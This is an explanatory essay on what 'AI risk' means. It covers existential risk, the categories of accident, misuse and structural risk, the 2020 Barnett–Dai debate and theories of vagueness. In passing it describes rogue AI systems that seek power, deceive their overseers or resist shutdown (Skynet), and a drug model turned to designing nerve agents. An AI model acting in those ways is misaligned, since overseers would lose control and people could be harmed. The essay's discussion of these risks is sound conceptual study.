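# Does a broad definition of "AI risk" make the term vague?

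## What has "AI risk" been taken to mean?

"AI risk" loosely refers to the harm that artificial intelligence could do, but researchers, companies and governments don't all use the phrase for the same harm. Some mean that a very capable AI system could escape human control and end civilization. Others also include terrorists using AI to design a weapon, or AI making two nuclear states more nervous of each other. Government-backed reports often go further and include job losses and made-up chatbot answers.

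People who work on the largest dangers measure them against an older concept, existential risk. The dispute over "AI risk" is hard to understand without that concept.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on the competing definitions, quotes his description of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ten years later Bostrom wrote of "premature" extinction and of potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" adds a value judgement to the definition, so a future can be long, busy and technologically advanced and still count as an existential catastrophe if it is bad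 enough.

Scholars broadly agree that extinction counts but disagree about what else does. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who counts extinction alone, though they also cite two works that call this the most common definition. Other writers include a worldwide collapse of civilization, a future in which humanity survives but falls far short of what it could have achieved, or suffering on an astronomical scale.

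The newer literature has not settled what "AI risk" means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints. In extinction, every living human has died. Irreversible collapse can leave people alive but unable to preserve or restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses any real influence over where civilization goes and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while living in comfort. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment on this account so long as people could still take the decisions back. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, include an optional note on people who are safe and well fed but adrift, because machines do everything worth doing better than they can. It is not obvious that this belongs on a list with extinction.

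In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries to say what the various definitions have in common, but first acknowledges that it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One of the choices Greaves sets out is whether to define existential catastrophe by how things turn out or by what one could have expected beforehand. Suppose a plague kills almost everyone and the few survivors, against all odds, rebuild. This was not an existential catastrophe if we go by the actual result, but it probably was if we go by humanity's prospects on the worst day of the plague. Any meaning of "AI risk" that borrows the word "existential" is unsettled in the same way.

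Existential risks also need to be distinguished from other very large disasters. Vold and Harris explain that Bostrom measures a disaster by its scope (how many people it affects) and its severity (how badly it affects them). An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs is at the extreme of both measures, while a large pandemic or a thinning ozone layer is less extreme and belongs to the broader class of global catastrophic risks. Grey and Segerie call a risk "catastrophic" if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery would still be possible. Many other authors use the word for anything from that level up to extinction.

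### Four ways for things to go wrong

"Existential" describes an outcome without specifying its cause. Writers on AI commonly distinguish several kinds of cause, four of which matter for the dispute.

An accident, in this literature, is a harm that comes from an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the everyday example of a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Vold and Harris set out a longer argument that an accident could be existential. Someone could build a system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so its goals might conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain sub-goals, such as making itself more intelligent,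 and some of these are bad for people. Vold and Harris conclude that someone could build an AI system that threatens humanity, but they decline to attach a probability to this.

Misuse is harm that someone intentionally uses AI to cause. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) start from the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 they released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The overview then describes a scenario in which a similar group uses an AI assistant to design and make a new pathogen. It supports this scenario with a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for finding harmless medicines and changed it to reward toxicity. The system did what its users asked, and within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including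 the nerve agent VX.

Structural risk arises from the incentives and institutions around AI, rather than from a single faulty system or ill-meaning user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence, which works only while each state can still strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers, a state might doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. In a crisis, it would then be under pressure to escalate early, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war need not involve AI in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

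Philosophical failure is harm that results when an AI system acts on or spreads a mistaken view of what is valuable or rational. In an old example, well-meaning programmers build a powerful AI to put their favourite political system, such as communism, into practice because they are sure it will make people happy. The code has no bugs, but the programmers are wrong about what will make people happy, and they have not instructed the AI to check their conclusion. In a variant, an AI system produces a convincing but false moral argument, and the people it persuades order something terrible.

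Real cases may combine these causes, and whether anyone can keep the four apart is itself part of the quarrel.

### The phrase before 2020

The earliest considered use of "AI risk" in the dispute dates from 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI strategy, was publishing a series called "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" on the discussion site LessWrong under the name lukeprog. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), the instalment of 31 March, gives a timeline of early ideas and arguments. The introduction to the series paired "the risk of AI-caused extinction" with the opportunity to shape a utopia that AI would build.

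That phrase is the closest the series comes to defining "AI risk". It specifies the outcome (extinction) and the source (AI), but not how AI would cause extinction. Muehlhauser's list of questions for the series is consistent with this, since it includes how to prevent an AI arms race and how safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations, which are structural matters in the vocabulary above. However, the phrase comes from an opening sentence meant to start a discussion and is not a carefully drafted definition.

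Later writers replaced extinction with existential risk. The change was easy because Bostrom's broader concept was already ten years old when Muehlhauser wrote, and many of the same people used both terms. Vold and Harris, who are typical, write mostly about extinction, as the least controversial case, and occasionally about other existential risks.

Policy researchers, meanwhile, often sorted AI risks by cause. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the division into misuse and accident had become "a prevailing approach in the field" by February 2019. They thought it left out too much, because both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways, and so to remedies aimed at that step. Their counterexample was the European railways before the First World War. On one well-known account,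 rigid mobilization timetables for the railways helped to start and spread the war, although the trains ran as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structural risk as a complement to misuse and accident, and two years later Vold and Harris organized their chapter around all three.

By 2019, "AI risks" ordinarily included misuse, at least among people who wrote about policy. They also had no minimum severity in mind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include faked videos, automated phishing and a single car crash alongside nuclear war. Someone who had learned the phrase from Muehlhauser's series and someone who had learned it from the policy literature could have talked for some time before noticing that they meant different things by it.

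### How overviews divide the subject

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four categories by source: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use means the same thing as misuse. The AI race is the structural category, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. The other two categories divide what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called accidents. Organizational risks are accidents like the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, in which people and complex systems fail together. For example, a laboratory might leak a dangerous model or suppress its staff's warnings. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue flawed or drifting goals, seek power or deceive the people in charge of them. The paper describes the problems of rogue AIs as more technical than the rest, and the accident argument above was about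 these problems.

So the meaning of "accident" is less settled than it looks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates misalignment from mistakes, and lists both alongside misuse and structural risks. Sienicki and Sienicki draw on the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and use almost the same four pathways: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment.

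None of these schemes has a heading for philosophical failure. The closest match is "value lock-in", which Grey and Segerie list among their systemic risks. It means that AI freezes today's moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. Counting philosophical mistakes as AI risk would therefore go beyond what the standard lists clearly include.

### Three readings

Most uses of the phrase come close to one of three readings.

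| Reading of "AI risk" | Causes it includes | How bad the harm must be | Something it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Technical accidents: an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend | Catastrophic, with existential outcomes chiefly in view | A pandemic that terrorists design with AI's help |
| Wide | Accidents, misuse, social causes and philosophical mistakes | Existential | A fatal crash of a self-driving car |
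| All-harms | Any cause | Any level | Only harms that do not come from AI |

A series of government-commissioned international reports on AI safety provides good examples of the all-harms reading. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition is common in risk management and sets no minimum, so the chance of even a minor harm counts as a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, accordingly discusses loss of human control over AI in the same chapter as fabricated information, weaker job prospects for young writers and loneliness among some users of AI companion apps. The 2026 report is still limited to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems.

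The report's headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which resemble the divisions above. It uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy, but the European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the mechanism, a difference noted in one of the report's footnotes.

The table also shows that "AI risk" can be widened to include more causes or milder harms. Grey and Segerie organize their survey by these two dimensions, cause (misuse, misalignment and systemic effects) and severity (from individual to existential harm). The wide reading adds only causes, such as terrorists, arms races and mistaken moral theories, and still requires the outcome to be existential. The all-harms reading adds both causes and milder harms. It alone includes the incidents collected in the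 AI Incident Database, such as biased hiring software and privacy leaks, which number a thousand or more by Grey and Segerie's count. An objection to counting biased hiring software as AI risk therefore doesn't apply to the wide reading.

Some documents fall between the readings. Hendrycks and colleagues include every kind of cause that the wide reading does, except philosophical failure, but they count only catastrophes, including those from which humanity could recover. Google DeepMind's threshold is harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which is also somewhere below existential. A definition can also be widened by severity alone, so that it counts every technical accident, even a car crash, but excludes misuse.

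Some researchers oppose a broad reading of "AI risk" because they fear the term will become a buzzword, used more for its associations than for any definite content. Matthew Barnett raised this worry in a 2020 exchange with Wei Dai on LessWrong. Those who prefer the broad reading, including Dai, answer that the phrase never meant only accidents and that limiting it to them would be arbitrary.

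## What harms were predicted from widening "AI risk", and what were the replies?

The title of Rohin Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020) prompted the exchange between Barnett and Dai. (Longtermists are people who give great weight to humanity's distant future.) The piece was issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making advanced AI safe. It summarized four conversations with researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic that AI safety problems would get solved "by default".

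In the comments, Shah predicted that after a clear enough warning of disaster, AI developers would not build very powerful systems until they could make one that did not deceive people or work against them. Dai replied that longtermists should then work on whatever that standard leaves out, such as philosophical problems, and Shah agreed. Dai wrote that the headline must then have meant "some forms of AI risk", and that this was worth clarifying. Shah answered that the optimism also covered the philosophical problems, but that "AI risk" now makes people think of technical accidents, as seemed to be the case in the four interviews.

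Barnett then went further, claiming that "AI risk" was "just a shorthand" for the accidental, technical kind and that researchers should have a norm of using it that way. Barnett objected in particular to adding philosophical failures and intentional harm, and listed five harms that might result, and Dai replied to all five.

### Unclear conversation

The first predicted harm was that people would no longer know what others meant by "AI risk". If the phrase can refer to the danger from a rogue system, a terrorist or a bad moral theory, listeners have to guess which is meant, so Barnett would reserve it for rogue systems. Dai thought it perfectly fine to let the phrase mean existential risk caused by AI, and to use more specific names for particular kinds of risk.

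Dai queried Shah's headline because the two defined "AI risk" differently, though each definition was clear enough. Dai would have had no reason to query it if everyone had used the narrow definition, or if everyone had used the wide one, since Shah would then have written something like "accidental AI risk". Dai made roughly this point to Shah, saying that "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk" (short for existential risk) were both good terms and that the two of them were only arguing over which one "AI risk" should abbreviate.

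So the first prediction is a good argument for having some convention, but not for Barnett's in particular. Supporting the narrow reading would require evidence that listeners misunderstand a wide convention more often than a narrow one. That isn't obvious, since "accident" has an everyday meaning too, and a robotics engineer might think of a machine that drives into a shelf. Barnett also agreed that, if people are confused, speakers should add "accidental" and "technical" whenever they can. Speakers who do that don't need "AI risk" on its own to have the narrow meaning.

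### A buzzword

Barnett's second prediction was that "AI risk" would become a buzzword if researchers broadened its definition, as had happened to "the Singularity", a name for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Barnett concluded that they should not broaden it. Dai asked what this would look like in practice. If the fear is that people will attach "AI risk" to projects unrelated to existential risk from AI, Dai argued, they could do that just as easily under the narrow definition.

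An example Barnett gave later in the thread supports Dai's position. Barnett wrote that many people who work in technology were frustrated that "machine learning" had become a buzzword. People had begun to equate it with AI rather than with statistics, so those who knew no statistics felt they could understand it. This happened even though "machine learning" has a fairly tight technical meaning that anyone can look up. Once there is money or prestige in a term, outsiders will use it no matter how specialists define it.

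The objection could still hold as a historical claim, but it would need a case in which specialists first widened their own definition and the term then lost content. Barnett did not show that "the Singularity" was such a case.

### Terminators

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war against humanity. Barnett predicted that journalists would project such scenarios onto "AI risk", and that they would have a justification, because even researchers would be saying the phrase could mean many different things. Dai replied that Terminator scenarios are technical accidents, just not very realistic ones. Skynet's makers wanted a defence system and it attacked them, so the narrow reading of "AI risk" includes such scenarios.

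Dai seems to be right about the films. In a 2022 essay that quotes the dialogue at length, the pseudonymous writer skluug points out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. This closely matches the standard argument that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* that the films are largely about AI that does not share its makers' goals.

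skluug mentions an article in which another journalist, Dylan Matthews, described the plot differently, with people building Skynet on purpose to slaughter other people. That would be misuse, which the narrow reading does exclude. But Matthews was arguing that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator, so his description only weakly supports Barnett.

Journalists also hadn't waited for a justification to illustrate AI articles with the Terminator. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reports a 2017 interview in which Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, recalled that every press article on AI used to come with a picture of the Terminator. LeCun thought the habit was already fading. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was still complaining about it.

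A few months before the exchange, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) in Scientific American's blog network. They equate the Terminator scenario with "an accidental AI takeover" and complain that it distracts people from the real risks, such as weapons and economic disruption. So they associate the Terminator with the narrow reading of "AI risk", and the other readings with the risks they take seriously. If the term meant only technical accidents, a picture of the Terminator would suit it better. Editors could illustrate an article about arms races or engineered pandemics with a different picture.

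Barnett could still say that the harm lies in the suggestion of malice, which the word "accidental" would dispel. The journalist Kelsey Piper told Yglesias in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagine robots that loathe humanity and conclude that the subject is ridiculous. That is a reasonable complaint about the films' reputation, if not their plots. But connecting it with the definition of "AI risk" would require evidence that press coverage mentions killer robots more often when a report uses a wide definition than when a similar report uses a narrow one.

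### One basket

Barnett's fourth worry was that if a single phrase covers several types of risk, outsiders may infer that all attempts to reduce "AI risk" are equally worthwhile. Dai answered that technical accidents already include problems that are not equally worth solving, and asked why Barnett wasn't worried about outsiders lumping those together.

In Shah's newsletter, for example, interviewee Adam Gleave stressed technical problems such as finding out what humans actually want and making AI systems robust. Shah worried more about how to build a system that is trying to do what people want. These problems all concern technical accidents, so a donor who had only the narrow definition would not know which to fund.

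Barnett conceded the point. A weaker version of the worry remains, because a broader category can include more unequal things, and treating them as equal could then do more harm. One could test whether people make this mistake by asking donors to divide a budget among the same projects, first under one heading and then under several. If donors spread the money more evenly because of the single heading, Barnett would have some support. Even then, better descriptions of the projects might help more than a narrower phrase.

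### Distrust from machine learning researchers

In the last of the five predictions, Barnett feared that machine learning researchers would start to distrust AI risk researchers, because people worried about the Terminator would be using the same term. Dai referred Barnett back to the earlier reply that these people are worried about a technical accident, so they could keep saying "AI risk" under the narrow reading too.

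The article by Zador and LeCun also counts against Barnett's argument here. LeCun is one of the most prominent machine learning researchers. He and Zador doubt that AI could take over by accident, but they think that people "almost certainly will" turn it into a weapon. Only the wide reading of "AI risk" includes this danger, which readers like them find believable. They are only two sceptics, though, and the philosophical part of the wide reading might put off other researchers.

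Distrust can also have causes unrelated to definitions, so it could arise under any of the three readings. The economist Robin Hanson, also interviewed for the newsletter, was bothered by the thousands of "fans" of AI safety who confidently predict doom and whose statements careful researchers cannot control. He argued that when doom does not arrive, the public will learn to ignore arguments about AI risk.

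I would not call Barnett's prediction refuted, but it lacks evidence. To support it, someone would have to describe the same research programme to machine learning researchers under each definition and find that they trust the programme less under the wide one.

### Dai's case for the wide reading

Even if all five predictions fail, it doesn't follow that the wide reading is better. Dai had separate arguments for it.

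One reply was that the broad usage had precedent: Muehlhauser had used "AI risk" broadly in 2012, and policy researchers routinely included misuse by 2019. Precedent is only a modest reason to keep a usage, since an old convention can be a bad one, but it matters for the five predictions because Barnett had presented them as the results of a change. If the phrase was broad from the start, the harms should already have been visible in 2020. Dai asked whether Barnett had observed any of them. Barnett was not sure that a narrower usage would have prevented anything, but had noticed that people outside the LessWrong community usually assume that AI risk is not technical and not about accidents.

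Shah expected most listeners to take "AI risk" to mean that an AI system accidentally pursues goals that are not our own. Barnett also defended the narrow reading but reported that most outsiders take the phrase to mean something else. Shah and Barnett may have been talking to different people, but two conflicting impressions do not tell us much about how the public uses the phrase.

Dai also argued that defining "AI risk" as "technical accidental AI risk" is like defining "apple" as "red apple". Someone who understands the words "AI" and "risk" will expect the phrase to cover AI risks in general, and Dai found that broader meaning more intuitive. Barnett agreed that the comparison was "troubling".

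This is also a problem for Dai, though a smaller one. Nothing in the words "AI risk" restricts them to existential risks, so taken literally they cover all harms from AI. Dai's definition leaves out fewer of these harms than Barnett's, but it still leaves out most of them. To defend the restriction, Dai has to appeal to precedent, since Muehlhauser was writing about extinction.

Dai's proposal included giving specific risks specific names. Dai sympathized with people who work mostly on technical accidents and would find it tiresome to keep typing "technical accidental AI risk", and suggested they could invent a shorthand or acronym so they wouldn't be tempted to use "AI risk" instead. Dai also made a separate argument that the borders between technical, philosophical and intentional risks were too blurry to be worth drawing.

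### The comparison with "biorisk"

Barnett answered the apple comparison by arguing that "biorisk" also has a narrower meaning than its parts suggest. Barnett said nobody would want it to include biodiversity loss, zombie uprisings or ordinary terrorism, even though terrorists are biological. Dai replied that the "bio" in "biorisk" is short for "bioweapon", as in "bioterrorism", whereas "AI" is a word in its own right. Barnett accepted this but had not known it, and took that as a sign of how easily such terms mislead. Barnett suggested that the real dispute should perhaps be about terms that are not self-explanatory.

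Dai's explanation doesn't fit how the World Health Organization (WHO) uses "biorisk". In guidance for laboratories, WHO (2006) defined the term to include accidental infection as well as theft, misuse and intentional release. WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) adds naturally occurring disease and counts harm to animals and the environment. A disease that wiped out a species of frog would seem to count as a biorisk, so biodiversity loss is not as clearly outside the term as Barnett assumed.

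But the WHO's usage supports Dai's broader position. Its definition includes natural, accidental and deliberate causes, so long as the harm comes from a biological event. The wide reading of "AI risk" similarly includes many causes with a single source. The WHO also has narrower words for parts of the subject, with "biosafety" for preventing accidental release and "biosecurity" for preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. Dai wanted much the same arrangement for AI.

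People may not learn a term even if it is specific. One scenario in the 2022 report features a new graduate student with some laboratory safety training who has never heard of "biosecurity".

### Barnett's case for "technical" and "accidental"

I think Barnett's best argument, which was not among the original five, was that people argue better about a problem when it is called "technical" or "accidental". In Barnett's experience, people who hear that a problem is technical tend to hold off on strong opinions until they understand it. Calling it accidental reduces polarization, presumably because there is no one to blame and so no sides to take.

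Barnett compared this with other fields. Physicists get frustrated when people think they can discuss the interpretation of quantum mechanics without knowing physics, on the grounds that it is philosophy. Economists emphasize their models and data because many people think that economics is mostly high-status opinion with some maths. Barnett also thought that an overly philosophical approach had done more harm than good in AI. Academic philosophers mostly discussed whether machines could be conscious or have rights, which Barnett considered low priorities. (Barnett made an exception for the work on decision theory that came out of LessWrong.)

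In support, Barnett cited Yudkowsky's warning to "beware of things that are fun to argue". The warning comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what goal to give a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky thought that people spend too much time arguing about the goal, when the harder and more urgent problem is how to build an AI that reliably keeps any goal without wiping out humanity. But in the same passage he calls the choice of goal "a life-or-death problem, but not *the* life-or-death problem", and warns that one can fail just as easily at the last step as at the first. So Yudkowsky agrees with Barnett about what to work on first, but treats a philosophical mistake as part of the same subject.

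Barnett's other example was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described in *Book Review* (2019) how he had grown closer to the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong that worries about AI. Barnett guessed that this happened because people had started talking about technical risks rather than philosophy or bad actors. Aaronson gave four reasons, and Barnett's quotation omits the first three: learning who his friends were during an online row, the astounding progress in deep learning, and the rise of the blogger Scott Alexander. The fourth was that "the AI-risk folks" had started to publish papers with problems he could imagine working on. That reason concerns their research, and Aaronson did not mention what they called it.

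In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), during a year spent working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson said that early work on AI alignment had looked like a priori philosophy, "almost a form of theology", with neither a mathematical theory nor data that could show researchers when they were wrong. That fits Barnett's guess about philosophy. But Aaronson thought that AI safety had become an empirical subject partly because people could now misuse systems like GPT. His examples were students who cheat on their homework and governments or companies that mass-produce propaganda and spam. For Aaronson, the bad actors Barnett had wanted to keep out of "AI risk" were part of what made the field worth joining.

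One could test Barnett's claim about the words "technical" and "accidental" by describing the same danger to people with and without them, and measuring how quickly and strongly people form opinions. If the claim is true, it is a reason to use those words explicitly. When "AI risk" alone is used to mean technical accidents, outsiders hear neither word, so the benefit is lost. Dai's proposal, under which people who mean technical accidents have to say so, would serve Barnett's purpose better.

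### Concessions, and Shah's doubt

Barnett told Dai, "I think you've mostly convinced me", mainly because of the historical argument, but kept some apprehension about using "AI risk" for "every type of risk arising from AI". That is the all-harms reading, though, and Dai was defending the wide one, so someone could share Barnett's apprehension and still accept everything Dai proposed.

Shah doubted that the question was up to the people discussing it. Shah wrote that the roughly five people reading the comments had two clear terms, while everyone else used "a confusing mishmash", and thought it would be hard to get everyone else to switch. Shah generally preferred to use words as other people do, rather than choose a definition and try to get everyone to adopt it.

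Barnett teasingly pointed out that Shah had campaigned against the phrase "slow takeoff" and in favour of "continuous takeoff". (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) Shah replied that "slow takeoff" has no settled meaning, since some people use it for progress without sudden jumps and others for progress that takes centuries. Shah said that "AI risk" had a much more settled meaning, at least among the wide audience Shah was writing for.

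Shah's case for the narrow reading therefore depends on how people use the phrase. If Barnett was right that most outsiders do not think of technical accidents when they hear it, "AI risk" has the same problem as "slow takeoff". By Shah's own standard, writers should then say which kind of risk they mean, which is all Dai had originally asked for.

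## When does a broad term become a vague one?

Barnett feared that "AI risk" would lose its content if people applied it to more kinds of cases. Critics of a wide definition often make the same complaint by calling it vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that people often call a word vague when they only mean that it is too general. Philosophers usually mean that a word has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. If critics mean only that the wide definition is very general, Dai can agree. They have a stronger objection if widening the term creates borderline cases.

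### Breadth, vagueness, ambiguity and drift

A term's breadth is how many kinds of cases it covers. A broad term can still be precise. For example, "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers, but there are no borderline primes.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Vagueness differs from ordinary ignorance, which better evidence could resolve, as when investigators don't yet know whether a software fault caused a blackout. Much of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind and does not come from the meaning of "AI risk".

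A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The word "uncle" is not ambiguous just because it applies to both mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers, since a single meaning covers both without specifying which parent.

"Child" is closer to "AI risk". It can mean anyone's offspring, including a grown man, or only offspring who are still young, so one meaning is roughly contained in the other. A speaker can clear up this ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, as Shah and Dai did for "AI risk" in a few comments. This doesn't settle borderline cases, because nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.

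Drift is a change in a term's meaning over time. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) gives the example of "awesome", which once meant "inspiring awe or dread" and now means "very good". Drift does not have to make a word broader or vaguer, but the word is ambiguous while some speakers use the old meaning and others use the new one.

Breadth and vagueness can occur in any combination:

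| | Fairly precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | "Any AI incident that kills 1,000 people" | "Any harm from AI" |
| **Narrow** | "A death in a collision with a driverless taxi in Paris in 2026" | "Technical accidental existential risk" |

The phrase "any AI incident that kills 1,000 people" covers faulty systems, terrorist attacks and wars, but in most cases one could apply it by counting the dead. It is only fairly precise, since a victim might die of injuries years later and people could disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, looks to logic and mathematics for precise terms, so a phrase about disasters should not have to be as precise as those.

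The term "technical accidental existential risk" excludes terrorism and war, but the word "technical" makes it vague. Suppose engineers discover that a system misreads its instructions, and their managers release it anyway. Someone could know everything that happened at that company and still not know whether to call the failure technical.

### Heaps and catastrophes

Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. After enough of these steps, one must conclude that a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument. The cases must be ordered along a relevant dimension, such as the number of grains. Neighbouring cases must differ so little that the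 word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not apply at the other.

"Global catastrophe" meets all three conditions. A disaster that kills one person is not a global catastrophe, and it is hard to believe that one more death could turn a disaster into a global catastrophe. But if we repeat that reasoning for eight billion deaths, we conclude that the death of everyone on Earth is not a global catastrophe.

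Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some think a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one particular grain does make the difference. Most think there is no fact about where the boundary lies. On either view, people who use the word cannot find a boundary by examining cases more closely.

Writers can set a boundary for a vague term. For example, Grey and Segerie reserved "catastrophic" for risks that would affect about a tenth of the world's population. It would be a mistake to ask whether a tenth is the true boundary. The encyclopedia article on vagueness suggests judging such a proposal by how simple it is, how much ordinary usage it preserves and how useful it is. A tenth is simple, but "about" and "affect" leave the definition somewhat vague.

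The definition of existential risk has the same problem. Extinction is a fairly sharp condition, but a "drastic" loss of humanity's prospects is a matter of degree. Barnett's proposal would not have removed this vagueness, because the narrow and wide readings of "AI risk" both use the concept of existential risk.

### Sartori's ladder

By 1970 political scientists wanted to compare governments all over the world, but their vocabulary came from Western experience. Many applied the old words to the new cases. Giovanni Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this practice conceptual stretching. He thought it made concepts shapeless, and he contrasted it with a sound way of making a concept broader.

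In logic, the extension of a word is the class of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. To widen a concept properly, one drops some of these properties. The concept then applies to more things, and the remaining requirements are as exact as before, so it becomes more general "without any loss of precision". People who stretch a concept want a larger extension without dropping any properties, so they blur the requirements until the new cases seem to fit. In Mair's (2008) summary, scholars have to reduce the number of properties a concept requires if they want it to apply to more cases.

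In an example Sartori borrowed from the sociologist Neil Smelser, the term "civil service" is useless for describing a society without a formal state. "Administration" is less associated with the modern state and so applies more widely, and "staff" applies more widely still. Sartori placed such terms on a ladder of abstraction. A scholar who moves up from "civil service" to "staff" knows what information the broader term leaves out. But calling a chieftain's retainers a civil service stretches the term, because readers can no longer tell whether it implies a state.

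A concept can also become too general. One school of theorists explained politics through the activity of groups, but Sartori complained that they never said what a group is not. If a concept applies to everything by definition, no observation can show whether it fits the world. Sartori therefore wanted a broad concept to keep at least one fairly precise property. If that wasn't possible, he wanted its users to be able to name something it excludes.

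### Widening "AI risk" one requirement at a time

On the narrow reading, "AI risk" means existential harm that comes from AI, that results from a technical failure (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend), and that nobody meant to happen.

The wide reading drops the technical failure and the lack of intent, and keeps the other two. By Sartori's rule this is a proper climb, because Dai openly gave up the requirements that the new cases don't meet. An example of a stretch would be keeping the definition "a system pursues goals its makers did not intend" and counting a terrorist's engineered pandemic under it, on the grounds that the company behind the AI never wanted anyone to make a pathogen. The pandemic would be an AI risk, as it is for Dai, but it would no longer be clear what it means for a system to pursue a goal.

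Dropping a requirement from a definition also removes the borderline cases that came with it. If a company racing a competitor releases a system with a known flaw, and the system escapes control and ends civilization, people could disagree about whether this was a technical accident. They don't need to settle that to apply the wide reading, just as one can call a man an uncle without knowing whether he is the mother's or the father's brother. The wide reading also covers cases on the border between accident and misuse, since it includes both.

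However, Sartori's assurance that the remaining requirements stay precise depends on what those requirements are. On the narrow reading, people seldom have to ask whether a harm comes from AI, because the system does the damage. If the crisis in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example ends in war, it is harder to say whether AI caused the war or merely contributed to it. The narrow reading clearly excludes this case because no system malfunctioned. On the wide reading, the case is borderline because it turns entirely on whether the war was "caused by AI". Moving from the narrow to the wide reading therefore removes some borderline cases and creates others, and the definitions alone don't show which group is larger.

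The all-harms reading drops the existential requirement too. People no longer have to decide whether a loss of humanity's prospects is drastic enough, but they do have to decide what counts as a harm. It is unclear whether annoyance at a chatbot's wrong answer counts, or losing customers to a business that uses AI. The reading still excludes some things, such as an earthquake, so it passes Sartori's minimal test. It could fail later if AI becomes part of most products and decisions, because nearly every harm would then have AI among its causes, and "AI risk" would be in the same position as "group".

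Even when a term is broadened properly, it conveys less about each case, which Sartori described as covering more by saying less. Someone who hears about an existential risk from AI learns where the danger comes from and how bad it could be, while someone who hears about an "AI risk" in the all-harms sense learns only that AI is involved and that somebody could be worse off. Some critics may mean this lack of detail when they call the term vague. If so, speakers can help them by giving more detail, without settling any borderline cases.

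### Concept creep

Sartori was advising scholars who widen their concepts on purpose, but words can also widen without anyone planning it. In *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) argued that his field's words for harm, such as "abuse", "trauma" and "prejudice", had come to cover far more, widening horizontally to new kinds of case and vertically to milder ones.

In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the word later spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, shunning and online intimidation, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or were aimed at someone of equal or higher power.

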